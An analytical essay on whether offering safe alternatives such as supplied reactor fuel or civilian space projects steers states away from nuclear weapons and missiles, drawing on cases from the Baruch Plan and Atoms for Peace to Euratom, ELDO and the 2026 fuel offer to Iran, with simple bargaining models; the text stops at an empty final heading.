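# Whether offering safe alternatives reduces dangerous technology development

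## What a safe alternative is and where the idea was tried

A safe alternative is a product, service or project that one party offers another so that the recipient can meet a need without developing something more dangerous. Nuclear fuel is the usual example. A country with nuclear power stations generally needs enriched uranium to run them. It can build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs, or buy fuel from a state that already has one. For eighty years, governments with nuclear technology have tried in various ways to make buying fuel attractive enough that other countries would not build enrichment plants.

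At talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, the US envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner offered Iran free American nuclear fuel if it gave up uranium enrichment. Accounts of the terms differ. Kelsey Davenport's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes free fuel for life for Iran's research reactors. According to Witkoff, Iran would stop enriching for ten years and the United States would pay for its fuel (TASS, *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*). The White House version also includes an end to sanctions and a joint civil nuclear programme with American investment (Iran International, *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes*, 2026). Iran refused, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked it.

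American officials meant the offer partly as a test. They argue in The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026) that a government with purely civilian aims would have taken the fuel. Davenport thinks the refusal was predictable. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right. President Trump had withdrawn in 2018 from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, and had joined Israeli strikes in June 2025 while diplomacy was under way. Fuel from the United States would also have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had raised this. A country that wanted only electricity and medical isotopes might well have refused under these conditions, so the refusal is weak evidence about what Iran wanted.

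The offer remained open after the war. A ceasefire came on 8 April and a memorandum on 18 June, but the two sides missed their August deadline for a final agreement, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). *США готовы поставлять Ирану ядерное топливо в обмен на отказ от обогащения* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az, reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said again in September that America could supply the fuel.

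Acceptance would not have settled much either, because a state can take the fuel and build the plant anyway. The important question is whether the recipient does more or less dangerous development than it would have done without the offer. Steering means that the offer leads the recipient to forgo or slow the dangerous technology. Diffusion means that the offer gives the recipient skills, equipment or cover that bring the technology closer. Hedging, which falls between the two, means that the recipient accepts the offer but keeps or builds the ability to do without it. Recipients often hedge against a cutoff, in which the supplier breaks its promise for political or commercial reasons. Suppliers try to meet that fear with assured supply, a promise backed by a contract, a stockpile or an institution.

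### Why reactor fuel and bomb material overlap

Much nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends. This is because most reactors and uranium bombs depend on the same isotope, uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classifies enriched uranium as low-enriched (LEU) below 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or above. Ordinary reactor fuel is under 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%.

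A state that enriches uranium for power stations has done most of the work of enriching it for bombs, and the same machines can do the rest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant could keep all 7, it would reach 5% enrichment after removing 860 of the other atoms, 20% after removing another 105, and 90% after removing a further 27. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and effort does not track the atom count exactly, but the proportions are a fair guide.

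The other route to a bomb uses plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically, and the owner can then use it in fresh reactor fuel or in a weapon.

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, set at 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU or 8 kg of plutonium. The agency also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn HEU or plutonium metal into the metal parts of a weapon, one to three months if it started with plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with LEU. These time estimates assume that the state already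 has every plant it needs and has tested every process.

The technical case for offering fuel is that a state without an enrichment plant does not meet that assumption. It receives uranium that would take longer to enrich to weapons grade, but not the plant needed to enrich it. Finished fuel is safer still than loose material. Witkoff was worried about the 45.5 kg of 20% uranium that Iran held in fuel assemblies for its Tehran research reactor, but Davenport points out that Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. Iran also had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at the time.

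### From international ownership to a treaty

*Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes the first systematic American attempt at such a bargain, made while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee that included his deputy Dean Acheson, the public-power administrator David Lilienthal and several veterans of the wartime bomb project, notably Robert Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which they produced in March 1946, divided atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved any of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, or turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium separation were therefore dangerous, and an international authority would run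 them. Any country would be free to use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, with some supervision, certain power reactors.

The committee acknowledged that safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make. It estimated that each kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous plants. An offer of this kind therefore moves the dangerous work elsewhere rather than eliminating it. The committee also relied heavily on "denaturing", which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with something that made it unsuitable for explosives but still usable in reactors. It accepted that later discoveries might undo this, and wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

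The committee's report, which the State Department published as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), also warned that sharing any of America's knowledge could speed up a rival's weapons effort. The committee expected any plan of international control to hasten the end of the American monopoly, which it thought was bound to end anyway.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, put a version of the scheme to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept international ownership of the dangerous plants and added swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. Baruch thought that the public had overestimated denaturing. He also warned that under the plan, a country that seized an international plant on its own soil might need only twelve months to build a bomb, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

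In December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* helps to explain the Soviet opposition. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his foreign minister attacked the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, wrote forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The plan's failure therefore shows little about how such an offer would have affected a government that had not yet decided whether to build one.

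President Eisenhower revived the idea in a different form on 8 December 1953 (Cleary gives the year as 1954). The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, and in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) assumed that the knowledge behind it would spread to other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers deposit uranium and other fissionable material in a "bank" run by a new international agency, which would allot it to medicine, agriculture and electricity. He said one advantage of the plan was that it could begin without agreement on worldwide inspection.

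In 1946, Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted to take the dangerous plants out of national hands before spreading the benefits. Eisenhower proposed to spread the benefits first, and Cleary notes that his speech did not mention the danger of fuel-making plants. Under the programme that followed, the United States sent small research reactors and fuel to developing countries. The United States supplied the Tehran reactor at issue in Geneva, which began running in 1967 on weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%. Argentina later converted it to 20% fuel. According to Davenport, Iran admitted in 2003 to carrying out undeclared plutonium-separation experiments there.

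The agency that Eisenhower proposed became the IAEA, which started work in 1957. According to Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech*, its founders charged it both with promoting nuclear power and with discouraging the spread of weapons. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University who has examined Atoms for Peace with a co-author as a possible model for governing AI, credits it with helping to create lasting institutions and norms, but also finds that it sped up proliferation in some cases. (Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the pursuit of them, to more states.)

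The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 put the bargain into law. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). The nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else acquire them (Article I) and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). As an inducement, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

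Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and governments still argue about whether the right extends to them. Cleary notes that the United States has traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged that it does. Many other governments are firmer. The US National Academies and the Russian Academy of Sciences held a workshop in Vienna in 2007 for *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, where participants from a range of countries rejected any agreement to give up enrichment or reprocessing permanently. Carl Robichaud, who has long worked on funding nuclear security research, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a state can meet all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Suppliers who want fewer enrichment plants therefore have no clear ban to enforce. They can refuse to sell the equipment and put pressure on the buyer, or they can try to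 make the plant unnecessary.

### Why scholars disagree about the results

Scholars disagree about whether offers of civilian nuclear technology can restrain a weapons programme. The historians John Krige and Jayita Sarkar argue that they can. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance: How "Atoms for Peace" Programs Cause Nuclear Insecurity* (2012) that such offers spread the means to build weapons. Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, accepts that civilian programmes carry a technical risk but argues that their political effects offset it.

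Much of the difficulty in deciding between them comes from selection, because suppliers do not choose at random which states get an offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten suspected states each have a 40% chance of pursuing a bomb, while ten others each have a 5% chance. Suppliers make offers to eight of the first group and two of the second, and the offers have no effect. On average, 33% of the states with an offer will then pursue the bomb, against 12% of those without, so the offers look harmful. If suppliers instead make eight offers to the second group and two to the first, the same ineffective offers seem to cut the risk by almost two thirds. Researchers can try to compare states with similar enemies, wealth and alliances, but allowing for what suppliers privately believed about each state is much harder.

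In the 1970s, the United States saw Iran as an ally that might also seek nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the Shah reportedly told an interviewer in Paris that his country would "without any doubt" get the bomb, and earlier than people expected. The Ford administration still wanted a nuclear agreement with him, Cleary writes, partly because his government was central to American policy in the region and partly because he might buy six to eight American reactors. Officials also feared that strict conditions would drive him to French or West German suppliers. They proposed that any reprocessing plant in Iran be multinational. Iran turned this down, and Henry Kissinger defended the idea in public but privately called it a "fraud". Reactor sales, the alliance and worry about a bomb all motivated the offer, and each could also have influenced what Iran did next.

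Cleary compares this case with American efforts over Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in the same decade and finds a mixed record. Leaders were most likely to show restraint when they thought their relationship with Washington was vital and believed that making fuel would endanger it. If that is right, some of the apparent successes of fuel offers were due to the alliance with Washington. The Geneva offer also came with sanctions relief, investment and the threat of American forces moving into the region, so even an acceptance would have shown little about how much the fuel itself mattered.

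Restraint is also harder to document than a nuclear test, because a country that doesn't build a plant may leave no record of why. According to the National Academies, Kazakhstan lost interest in having its own enrichment plant after it joined a Russian-led enrichment centre at Angarsk. The centre changed the outcome only if Kazakhstan would otherwise have built the plant.

Old forecasts are a poor substitute for the missing comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. His defence secretary had named eight likely candidates. China, India, Israel and South Africa went on to build weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. The treaty bargain might explain why fewer states built weapons than forecast, or the forecasts might have been too pessimistic. Robichaud gives most of the credit to security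 guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a norm against acquiring the bomb.

The number of cases is also small. Robichaud counts about a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, and only a few of those decisions depended on an offer of something safer. Reclassifying one or two countries can therefore change the apparent answer. Classifying them also requires judgement, because about two dozen states without nuclear weapons keep part of the capacity to make them, and a scholar could record any of these states as a success for restraint or as a case of hedging.

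## When an offer changes the decision to build

A government deciding whether to build an enrichment plant or buy fuel faces much the same choice as a manufacturer deciding whether to make a component or buy it. But the government may want the plant for what else it could produce, and other governments may punish it for building one.

A simple model puts these considerations together. C is the cost of building the capability and P is the price of buying the safe alternative. W is the value the recipient puts on the dangerous capability itself, over and above the need that the alternative meets. There is a chance q of a cutoff, which would cost the recipient L. S is the penalty it expects for building, such as sanctions or an attack. Building costs C + S − W overall and buying costs P + qL, so the recipient builds if

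W + qL > (C − P) + S

The reasons to build are on the left and the reasons to buy are on the right. Nobody can measure W or S very precisely, so the model is more useful for tracing the effect of a change than for predicting what a particular government will do.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. At the start, C = 10, P = 4, S = 3, q = 0.3, L = 10 and W = 2.

| Situation | W + qL | (C − P) + S | Choice |
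|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 9 | Buy |
| Chance of a cutoff rises to 0.8 | 10 | 9 | Build |
| Supplier's help cuts the cost of building to 7 | 5 | 6 | Buy |
| With that help, a new threat raises W to 4 | 7 | 6 | Build |
| Same threat, but no help | 7 | 9 | Buy |

The same offer can steer at first and diffuse later, as in the third row. The supplier has trained the recipient's engineers or sold it equipment, so the recipient could now build its own plant more cheaply. It still buys, and the offer looks like a success. Then a hostile neighbour arms itself, W rises to 4, and the recipient builds. It would not have built if it had received only the fuel.

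How likely this is depends on why the recipient wants the technology. In the example, help lowers the threshold for building from W = 6 to W = 3. A country that only wants electricity has a W near zero, far below both thresholds, so training it does little harm. A country with some interest in a bomb is much closer to the threshold.

The offer's effect also depends on what the recipient would have done without it. If the only other fuel on sale had cost 9 instead of 4, the recipient would have built the plant at the outset (5 against 4). The package of cheap fuel and training would then have delayed construction until the new threat appeared, and that delay might be quite valuable.

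A successful offer can also undermine itself, because a cutoff would hurt the recipient more as it builds more reactors that run on imported fuel. If L reaches 25, the recipient at the starting point would build after all (9.5 against 9). A second supplier helps. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, estimate that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input, so buyers can gain a lot of security by diversifying. By contrast, actual restrictions in the chip industry encourage stockpiling, substitution and domestic research over time, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

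Threats deter building only if the recipient believes that not building makes punishment less likely. Suppose the recipient would lose 6 if punished, and thinks the chance of punishment is 80% if it builds and 30% if it doesn't. S is then the 50-point difference times 6, or 3. If the recipient comes to think the chance is 80% either way, S falls to zero, and a recipient that has had the supplier's help will build (5 against 3).

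The political scientist Reid Pauly thinks that governments routinely neglect this. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites various counts in which American threats succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more believable also makes the promise to withhold punishment if the target complies less believable. The target may face several demands at once, or several governments that can each punish it, and a confession may only invite further threats. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) made a similar point about sanctions policy, urging the United States to make sure that countries receive benefits for restraining their nuclear programmes.

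### Hedging

Many states hedge by buying some technology and building some themselves. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite uses "nuclear hedging" to explain why many states stopped short of the bomb but kept the option of making one.

A recipient can hedge against a cutoff without building anything dangerous. Suppose the recipient at the starting point can spend 1 on a fuel stockpile that would halve the damage from a cutoff. With q at 0.3, the stockpile cuts its expected loss from 3 to 1.5, so it is worth buying. A small enrichment plant at the same price might give the same protection, but the recipient would also learn from it how to build a large one. If this lowers C to 7, the recipient reaches the position in the third row of the table without the supplier's help.

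A supplier may find it hard to tell whether a state is protecting its electricity supply or preparing for a bomb, and the state itself may not have decided. Mattiacci and Jones find that nuclear latency, the technical capacity to make nuclear weapons without having made them, increases the likelihood that a state will pursue and acquire them. This link may exist partly because states that already wanted a bomb have more reason to acquire the capacity. A state can also sign a deal while keeping open the option of building a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how a determined proliferator, when forced by pressure or technical trouble, may bargain to relieve sanctions or protect its nuclear plants.

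### Paying a state not to build

In the make-or-buy model, the offer is fixed. But a government that fears a rival's weapons programme can work out what the rival would gain by arming and offer that much, in whatever form the rival wants. In 2009 William Spaniel, now a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, watched President Obama urge Iran to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for concessions. Spaniel recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he set out to prove such a deal could never work, but the mathematics showed that it could.

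*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly over a set of benefits, with no final round. One state can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would improve its bargaining position from then on. The other can make concessions or launch a preventive war. In the basic version, the second state can also see whether the first is building.

An invented example shows why a deal can last. Suppose the benefits are worth 100 a year. The potential builder would get 30 without weapons and 50 with them, and the weapons would cost it 8 a year, spread over time. Arming is therefore worth 42 a year. If the other state offers 42, the builder gains nothing by cheating, because it would spend 8 a year to get 8 more. The other state keeps 58 instead of the 50 it would keep against an armed rival, and this gain of 8 comes from the money not spent on weapons.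 It also has no reason to stop paying, since the builder would then arm.

The potential builder stays unarmed even without concessions if the other state can credibly threaten preventive war, or if weapons cost more than they would bring in, which in this example means more than 20 a year. When neither condition holds, Spaniel finds that the other state makes concessions immediately and the potential builder accepts.

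Such concessions reduce W, because they give the recipient some of what it could have won with a bomb. Cheap fuel, by contrast, widens the gap between C and P but doesn't change the political value of a bomb. A state that wants weapons as leverage over a rival may therefore take little interest in fuel, however generous the terms.

In Phil Arena's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a state can benefit when its own weapons become more expensive, provided it finds the cost bearable but unattractive. If weapons are too cheap, the state can demand so much in return for not building them that its rival no longer wants a deal.

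This matters most when the rival cannot see whether the other side is building. Suppose that in the example above, the rival could expect 60 a year from a preventive war, after costs. Paying 42 leaves it with 58, so it won't pay. It also cannot rely on the threat of war, because it doesn't know when to carry it out. Both sides have to guess, so the builder sometimes builds and the rival sometimes attacks, occasionally when nothing is being built. If weapons cost 10 instead of 8, a payment of 40 is enough. The rival keeps 60, and a deal becomes possible. The potential builder is better off too, since it gets 40 for certain instead of a share of what is left after weapons spending and war. Spaniel argues that weapons inspections work partly by raising the cost of building, because inspectors cannot see everything but do rule out the cheapest places to build.

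Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose own model treats hidden programmes as a cause of war, disagreed with Spaniel over how this applied to Iraq. Spaniel thought that uncertainty could not explain the American invasion of 2003, because Saddam Hussein began cooperating with inspectors once 100,000 American troops had arrived in Kuwait, and Washington ignored him. Debs and Monteiro replied that the chief inspector's reports remained ambiguous up to the war. They added that a clean inspection was not enough, because the United States doubted it would catch a future Iraqi programme even if there was none at the time. That seems right for offers in general, because a supplier provides benefits over many years in exchange for restraint, and one good inspection covers only the present.

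*Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) gives two main reasons why some states arm even if bargains can work. One is that the potential builder may expect to lose the ability to build. Its rival would then have no reason to keep making concessions, so the builder may arm while it still can. A state that dismantles its plants and lets its engineers move to other jobs also gives up its means of enforcing the deal. Hedging, or keeping some capacity to build, may therefore be what persuades a state to sign.

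The other reason is that a rival may not know how capable the state is, or what it has already done. Suppose the rival in the example doesn't know whether weapons would cost the builder 4 a year or 16. A capable builder would need at least 46 to stay unarmed, and a less capable one at least 34. Either would accept an offer of 46, which leaves the rival with 54. An offer of 34 leaves the rival with 66 if the builder is less capable, and 50 if the builder is capable and arms. Leaving war aside, the low offer is better for the rival on average unless the chance that the builder is capable exceeds 75%. So even the rival's best offer can leave a substantial risk that the other side builds.

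Technical help might reduce a donor's uncertainty about how good the recipient's scientists are. In *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel, 2022), assistance speeds up the recipient's route to a bomb but also reveals its scientists' ability, which helps the donor judge what else to offer. Donors sometimes find this information worth the risk, but it can also mislead them. A donor that rightly thought the recipient was competent may see signs of incompetence and offer too little, leading the recipient to start the programme the donor wanted to prevent.

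### Bargaining as the bomb gets closer

Spaniel's basic model largely leaves out how far a programme has advanced, which is central to Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, a state works towards a bomb and makes progress partly by luck, while a rival watches with imperfect intelligence. Without a deal, the rival waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Depending on luck, the result is a bomb that surprises the rival, a crisis that passes or a war based on a mistaken estimate.

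Bas and Coe show that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one, because both sides' gains come from avoiding that conflict. They expect most deals to come early, when a state's programme is rudimentary, or late, when its rival believes the programme is close to success. A late deal is more strongly enforced, because the rival would respond to cheating with an immediate attack instead of just sanctions. It also has to be more generous, because the state has more to give up.

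However, a state may foresee the generous deal. It will then turn down the early offer and continue its programme to be paid more later. In the make-or-buy example, an expected payment worth 2 would add as much to W as the new military threat did, so a recipient that had already received technical help would start building even without a threat. A supplier's generosity to one advanced programme could also encourage other governments to start their own, if they expect the same treatment.

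Bas and Coe report that the history of deals over nuclear programmes supports their predictions. That evidence is suggestive at best, because there have been so few programmes and luck played such a large part in each.

The two theories also differ on whether it helps to make weapons harder to build. Spaniel finds that a higher cost of building them often benefits both sides. Bas and Coe find that slowing a programme down, or watching it more closely, can sometimes encourage proliferation. A rival that thinks it has plenty of time or good warning will wait longer before acting, and a lucky programme may finish before it does. Safeguards add to the cost, cause delay and provide warning, and theory alone does not settle which effect is largest.

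### Evidence that would separate steering from diffusion

The best evidence that an offer changed a government's decision would be a plan to build that existed before the offer. The government might have chosen a site for an enrichment plant, set aside money and asked for bids, then cancelled the project soon after securing a fuel contract. The case would be stronger if its allies and enemies had stayed the same.

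Researchers can look for diffusion by checking whether engineers trained under a civilian programme later worked on weapons, and whether imported machinery saved the weapons programme time. They can also compare countries that received fuel alone with countries that received fuel and training. In the worked example, training makes a difference only once a threat raises W from 2 to 4, so comparing all trained countries with all untrained ones would obscure the effect. Researchers would learn more from countries that received training and later acquired a dangerous enemy, though they may have to follow them for decades.

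A state's response to more secure fuel also helps show why it wants its own plant. With several suppliers and a large stockpile, q and L should both be small. A recipient that still pays more for its own plant, and risks sanctions, must put a high value on the plant itself. That value could come from prestige, industrial ambition or a bomb, or the recipient may simply not trust the suppliers. Secrecy helps narrow down the motive, because a hidden plant is hard to explain as a bid for a better deal. A state that wants payment for stopping needs its rival to know that it has something to stop, and Benson and Wen (2012) find that any gains from extortion under ambiguity are also available under inspections.

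Cutoffs may provide a cleaner test than offers, because suppliers sometimes impose them for reasons unrelated to the customer. A change of law or a commercial dispute in the supplier's country can raise q suddenly without changing W. If the customer then starts work on its own plant, the supply had probably kept it from building one earlier.

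## Diverting money and scientists into civilian projects

A civilian project can also hinder a weapons programme by using up money and people it needs. Satellite launchers and long-range missiles both require years of work from rocket engineers, and power reactors and bombs both require nuclear physicists. Hubert Humphrey, Lyndon Johnson's vice-president in the 1960s, called this kind of diversion "positive disarmament". He wanted to keep other countries' laboratories busy with work that the US government found acceptable.

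Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 rocket engineers. A satellite launcher needs 600 of them and a missile needs 500, so the country can't staff both. If a foreign partner makes the launcher attractive enough, the country has to delay the missile. But if the partner also trains another 100 engineers, or supplies designs that let 500 people do the launcher work, the country can staff both. And once the launcher flies, 600 experienced rocket engineers are free for other work, including the missile.

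A civilian project diverts money and scientists only if it takes more of them than it brings. The best project for the supplier's purpose is therefore an expensive one that the recipient mostly pays for and staffs itself, but the recipient would naturally prefer a cheap one that comes with training.

In the make-or-buy model, diversion raises C, the cost of building the dangerous capability, because every engineer who moves to weapons work sets back a civilian project the government cares about. It may also lower W, the value of the capability, if a satellite satisfies some of the desire for prestige that made a bomb appealing.

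John Krige reconstructed several American attempts at diversion in *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (2016). Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues discuss the book in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 9-19* (2017), which includes a reply from Krige. American officials had other reasons to cooperate, as they thought that allies who relied on American expertise and materials would be easier to influence, and that joint projects would show how advanced those allies were. They had also seen that when the United States ended its wartime nuclear collaboration with Britain, the British started their own bomb programme, and the Americans knew less about it than they would have as partners.

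### Euratom

From 1955 the State Department encouraged Western European governments to pool their civilian nuclear work in a new European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). It hoped to tie West Germany to the West and keep German nuclear work inside institutions shared with France. Krige (2016), in *The United States and the Promotion of Euratom, 1955–56*, treats European integration as an instrument of non-proliferation. As inducements, the United States offered enriched uranium and help with power reactors. Officials expected that Europeans who bought American fuel would come to depend on it and have less left to spend on bombs.

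European governments accepted Euratom but few of the restraints. France insisted on its freedom to develop nuclear weapons, West Germany wanted more control over its own nuclear material, and Britain stayed out. Governments that wanted American help generally preferred to deal with Washington one to one. By the late 1950s Europeans also had much more nuclear knowledge of their own, which made the American offer less valuable. When Euratom began work in 1958, it was far weaker than American officials had imagined, and France tested a bomb in 1960.

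The Americans were divided as well. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, feared that secrets shared with Euratom would leak to the French. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also hindered cooperation because it did not recognise a supranational body as a partner for nuclear contracts.

Diversion fairly clearly failed in France, which took part in Euratom and built the bomb anyway. West Germany did not build one, but it was also under heavy pressure from the United States, so it is impossible to tell how much Euratom contributed.

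### Satellites instead of missiles

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 made space a source of national prestige, and space programmes were extremely expensive. They share much of their technology with missile programmes, but American officials saw a useful difference in the fuel. Crews usually have to load a liquid-fuelled rocket shortly before launch, which is acceptable for a satellite but leaves a missile exposed to attack. Solid fuel can sit in a missile for years, ready to fire. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, associated liquid fuel with space launchers and multinational organisations, and solid fuel with missiles and national programmes. The United States could therefore encourage multinational work on liquid-fuelled space launchers and withhold help with national solid-fuelled missiles.

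Johnson proposed a joint space project to the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, in December 1965. The historian Alex Wellerstein, one of Krige's reviewers, says West Germany was only somewhat interested in a space programme. The main joint project that followed was Helios, a pair of German-built probes that American rockets sent towards the sun in 1974 and 1976. Two scientific probes in ten years can't have taken up much of the engineering capacity of one of the world's largest industrial economies, so Helios is weak evidence that diversion kept West Germany from building missiles.

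Western European governments already had a more ambitious project. In 1962 they had signed a treaty to create the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), whose origins Sebesta describes in *Choosing its own way*. ELDO was building a satellite launcher whose first stage, Blue Streak, had begun as a British nuclear missile. Britain thought the project was a waste of money and moved to leave in 1966.

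Washington wanted ELDO to survive because engineers who lost their work on a joint European launcher might move to national missiles. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 354* (1966), sent on 29 July to the heads of the departments and agencies involved, called it "a matter of urgency" to define how far the United States would cooperate. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, which also went to five other capitals, Ball asked diplomats to tell influential European officials that the tone of a recent report worried the Americans, and to press for a more constructive atmosphere.

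Krige found that Britain stayed in ELDO because the penalties for leaving would have cost more than remaining. Some in Britain saw American technical assistance as a "trap" that would let Washington control what they did. ELDO's rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and France deployed its own solid-fuel missiles in 1971.

The State Department wanted to help ELDO, but a directive of September 1965 restricted American help with foreign communications satellites, which might compete with American ones. Europeans could not be sure that the United States would launch such satellites for them, and this uncertainty contributed to their decision in 1973 to build the Ariane launcher, which later took most of the world's commercial launch market. The Europeans were hedging against a cutoff, as a buyer of reactor fuel might, but Ariane was a civilian launcher with liquid-fuelled main stages, so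 the United States had little reason to object to it on proliferation grounds.

After China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, American officials also proposed positive disarmament for India and Japan. Japan never built a bomb. India accepted American space aid but still found the resources for a nuclear programme, which led to a test in 1974. Ori Rabinowitz, another reviewer, wanted Krige to examine this contrast, which the book does not discuss. Japan was a treaty ally under American protection and India was not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of space aid alone. But India's case contradicts the assumption that a country of moderate means could not afford both programmes.

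India's space programme may also be a case of diffusion. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against exports of weapons technology, traces foreign help with India's Agni missile back to the 1960s. In November 1963 the United States began India's space programme by launching a small research rocket from Indian soil. The launch came almost a year before China's test, so it was not part of Humphrey's approach, but it was the same kind of help. Foreigners continued to assist the programme even after seven Western governments agreed in 1987 to restrict missile technology. The most prominent helper was West Germany, which Washington had tried to steer towards peaceful space work two decades earlier. This history shows that the help reached the missile programme, but not how many years it saved, which would depend on what Indian engineers could have done alone.

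### Whether the offers were too weak or the idea was wrong

Krige and Sarkar (2018), in *US technological collaboration for nonproliferation*, dispute the common scholarly view that nuclear assistance makes proliferation more likely. They argue from the historical record that the United States often gave technical help to inhibit proliferation. Their cases are Israel and Egypt, India, and West Germany.

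The claim that US officials meant the aid to divert money and scientists from weapons is well supported. Krige's archival work shows officials thinking hard about which technologies would make poor weapons, which counts against accounts that treat the spread of civilian technology as carelessness or salesmanship. The results are less favourable. Of the four recipients, Israel and India built nuclear weapons, while Egypt and West Germany did not. The aid might still have delayed the Israeli and Indian programmes or made them smaller, but showing this would take evidence that engineers or money moved from weapons work to civilian projects. Washington was also trying to stop a bomb in each of these cases, so the recipients probably had a higher than average interest in building one, which makes two failures out of four weaker evidence against the approach.

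The reviewers in the roundtable by Nuti and colleagues admired Krige's book but drew different lessons. Wellerstein thought its cases showed the limits of technological influence, because European governments understood what the Americans were doing and reshaped the offers to suit themselves. Krige replied that the idea failed mostly because it needed close cooperation between the State Department and the agencies that held the technology, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA, and fear of leaks made that cooperation impossible.

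If Krige is right, positive disarmament could do more than the record shows, because nobody fully tried it. This seems more plausible for West Germany, where better coordination in Washington might have produced a bigger project, than for France or Britain. Coordination would hardly have changed the mind of a French government that wanted its own bomb, or lowered the cost of ELDO to Britain. The agencies' fears were also reasonable. In the example of the 1,000 engineers, the extra training or better designs that would make an offer more attractive would also let the recipient build the missile.

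Sarkar, who reviewed the book a year before publishing with Krige, was also not certain that the method could work on an adversary, because the countries in the book were industrialised allies that already worked closely with the United States. A supplier needs access to a country's laboratories and some influence over its choices, which usually come from an existing relationship. Krige answered that collaboration with adversaries was possible, and pointed to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, whose contacts with North Korean scientists had revealed much about their enrichment programme. But those contacts did not draw North Korean engineers away from weapons.

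Krige's broader reply is more persuasive. He accepts that collaboration lowers the financial cost of a weapons programme, but adds that isolation lowers the political penalty, because a government already under sanctions has less to lose by going ahead. In the make-or-buy model, help lowers C and isolation lowers S, the extra penalty a state expects for building. A supplier that withholds all help therefore also risks encouraging a weapons programme.

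### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

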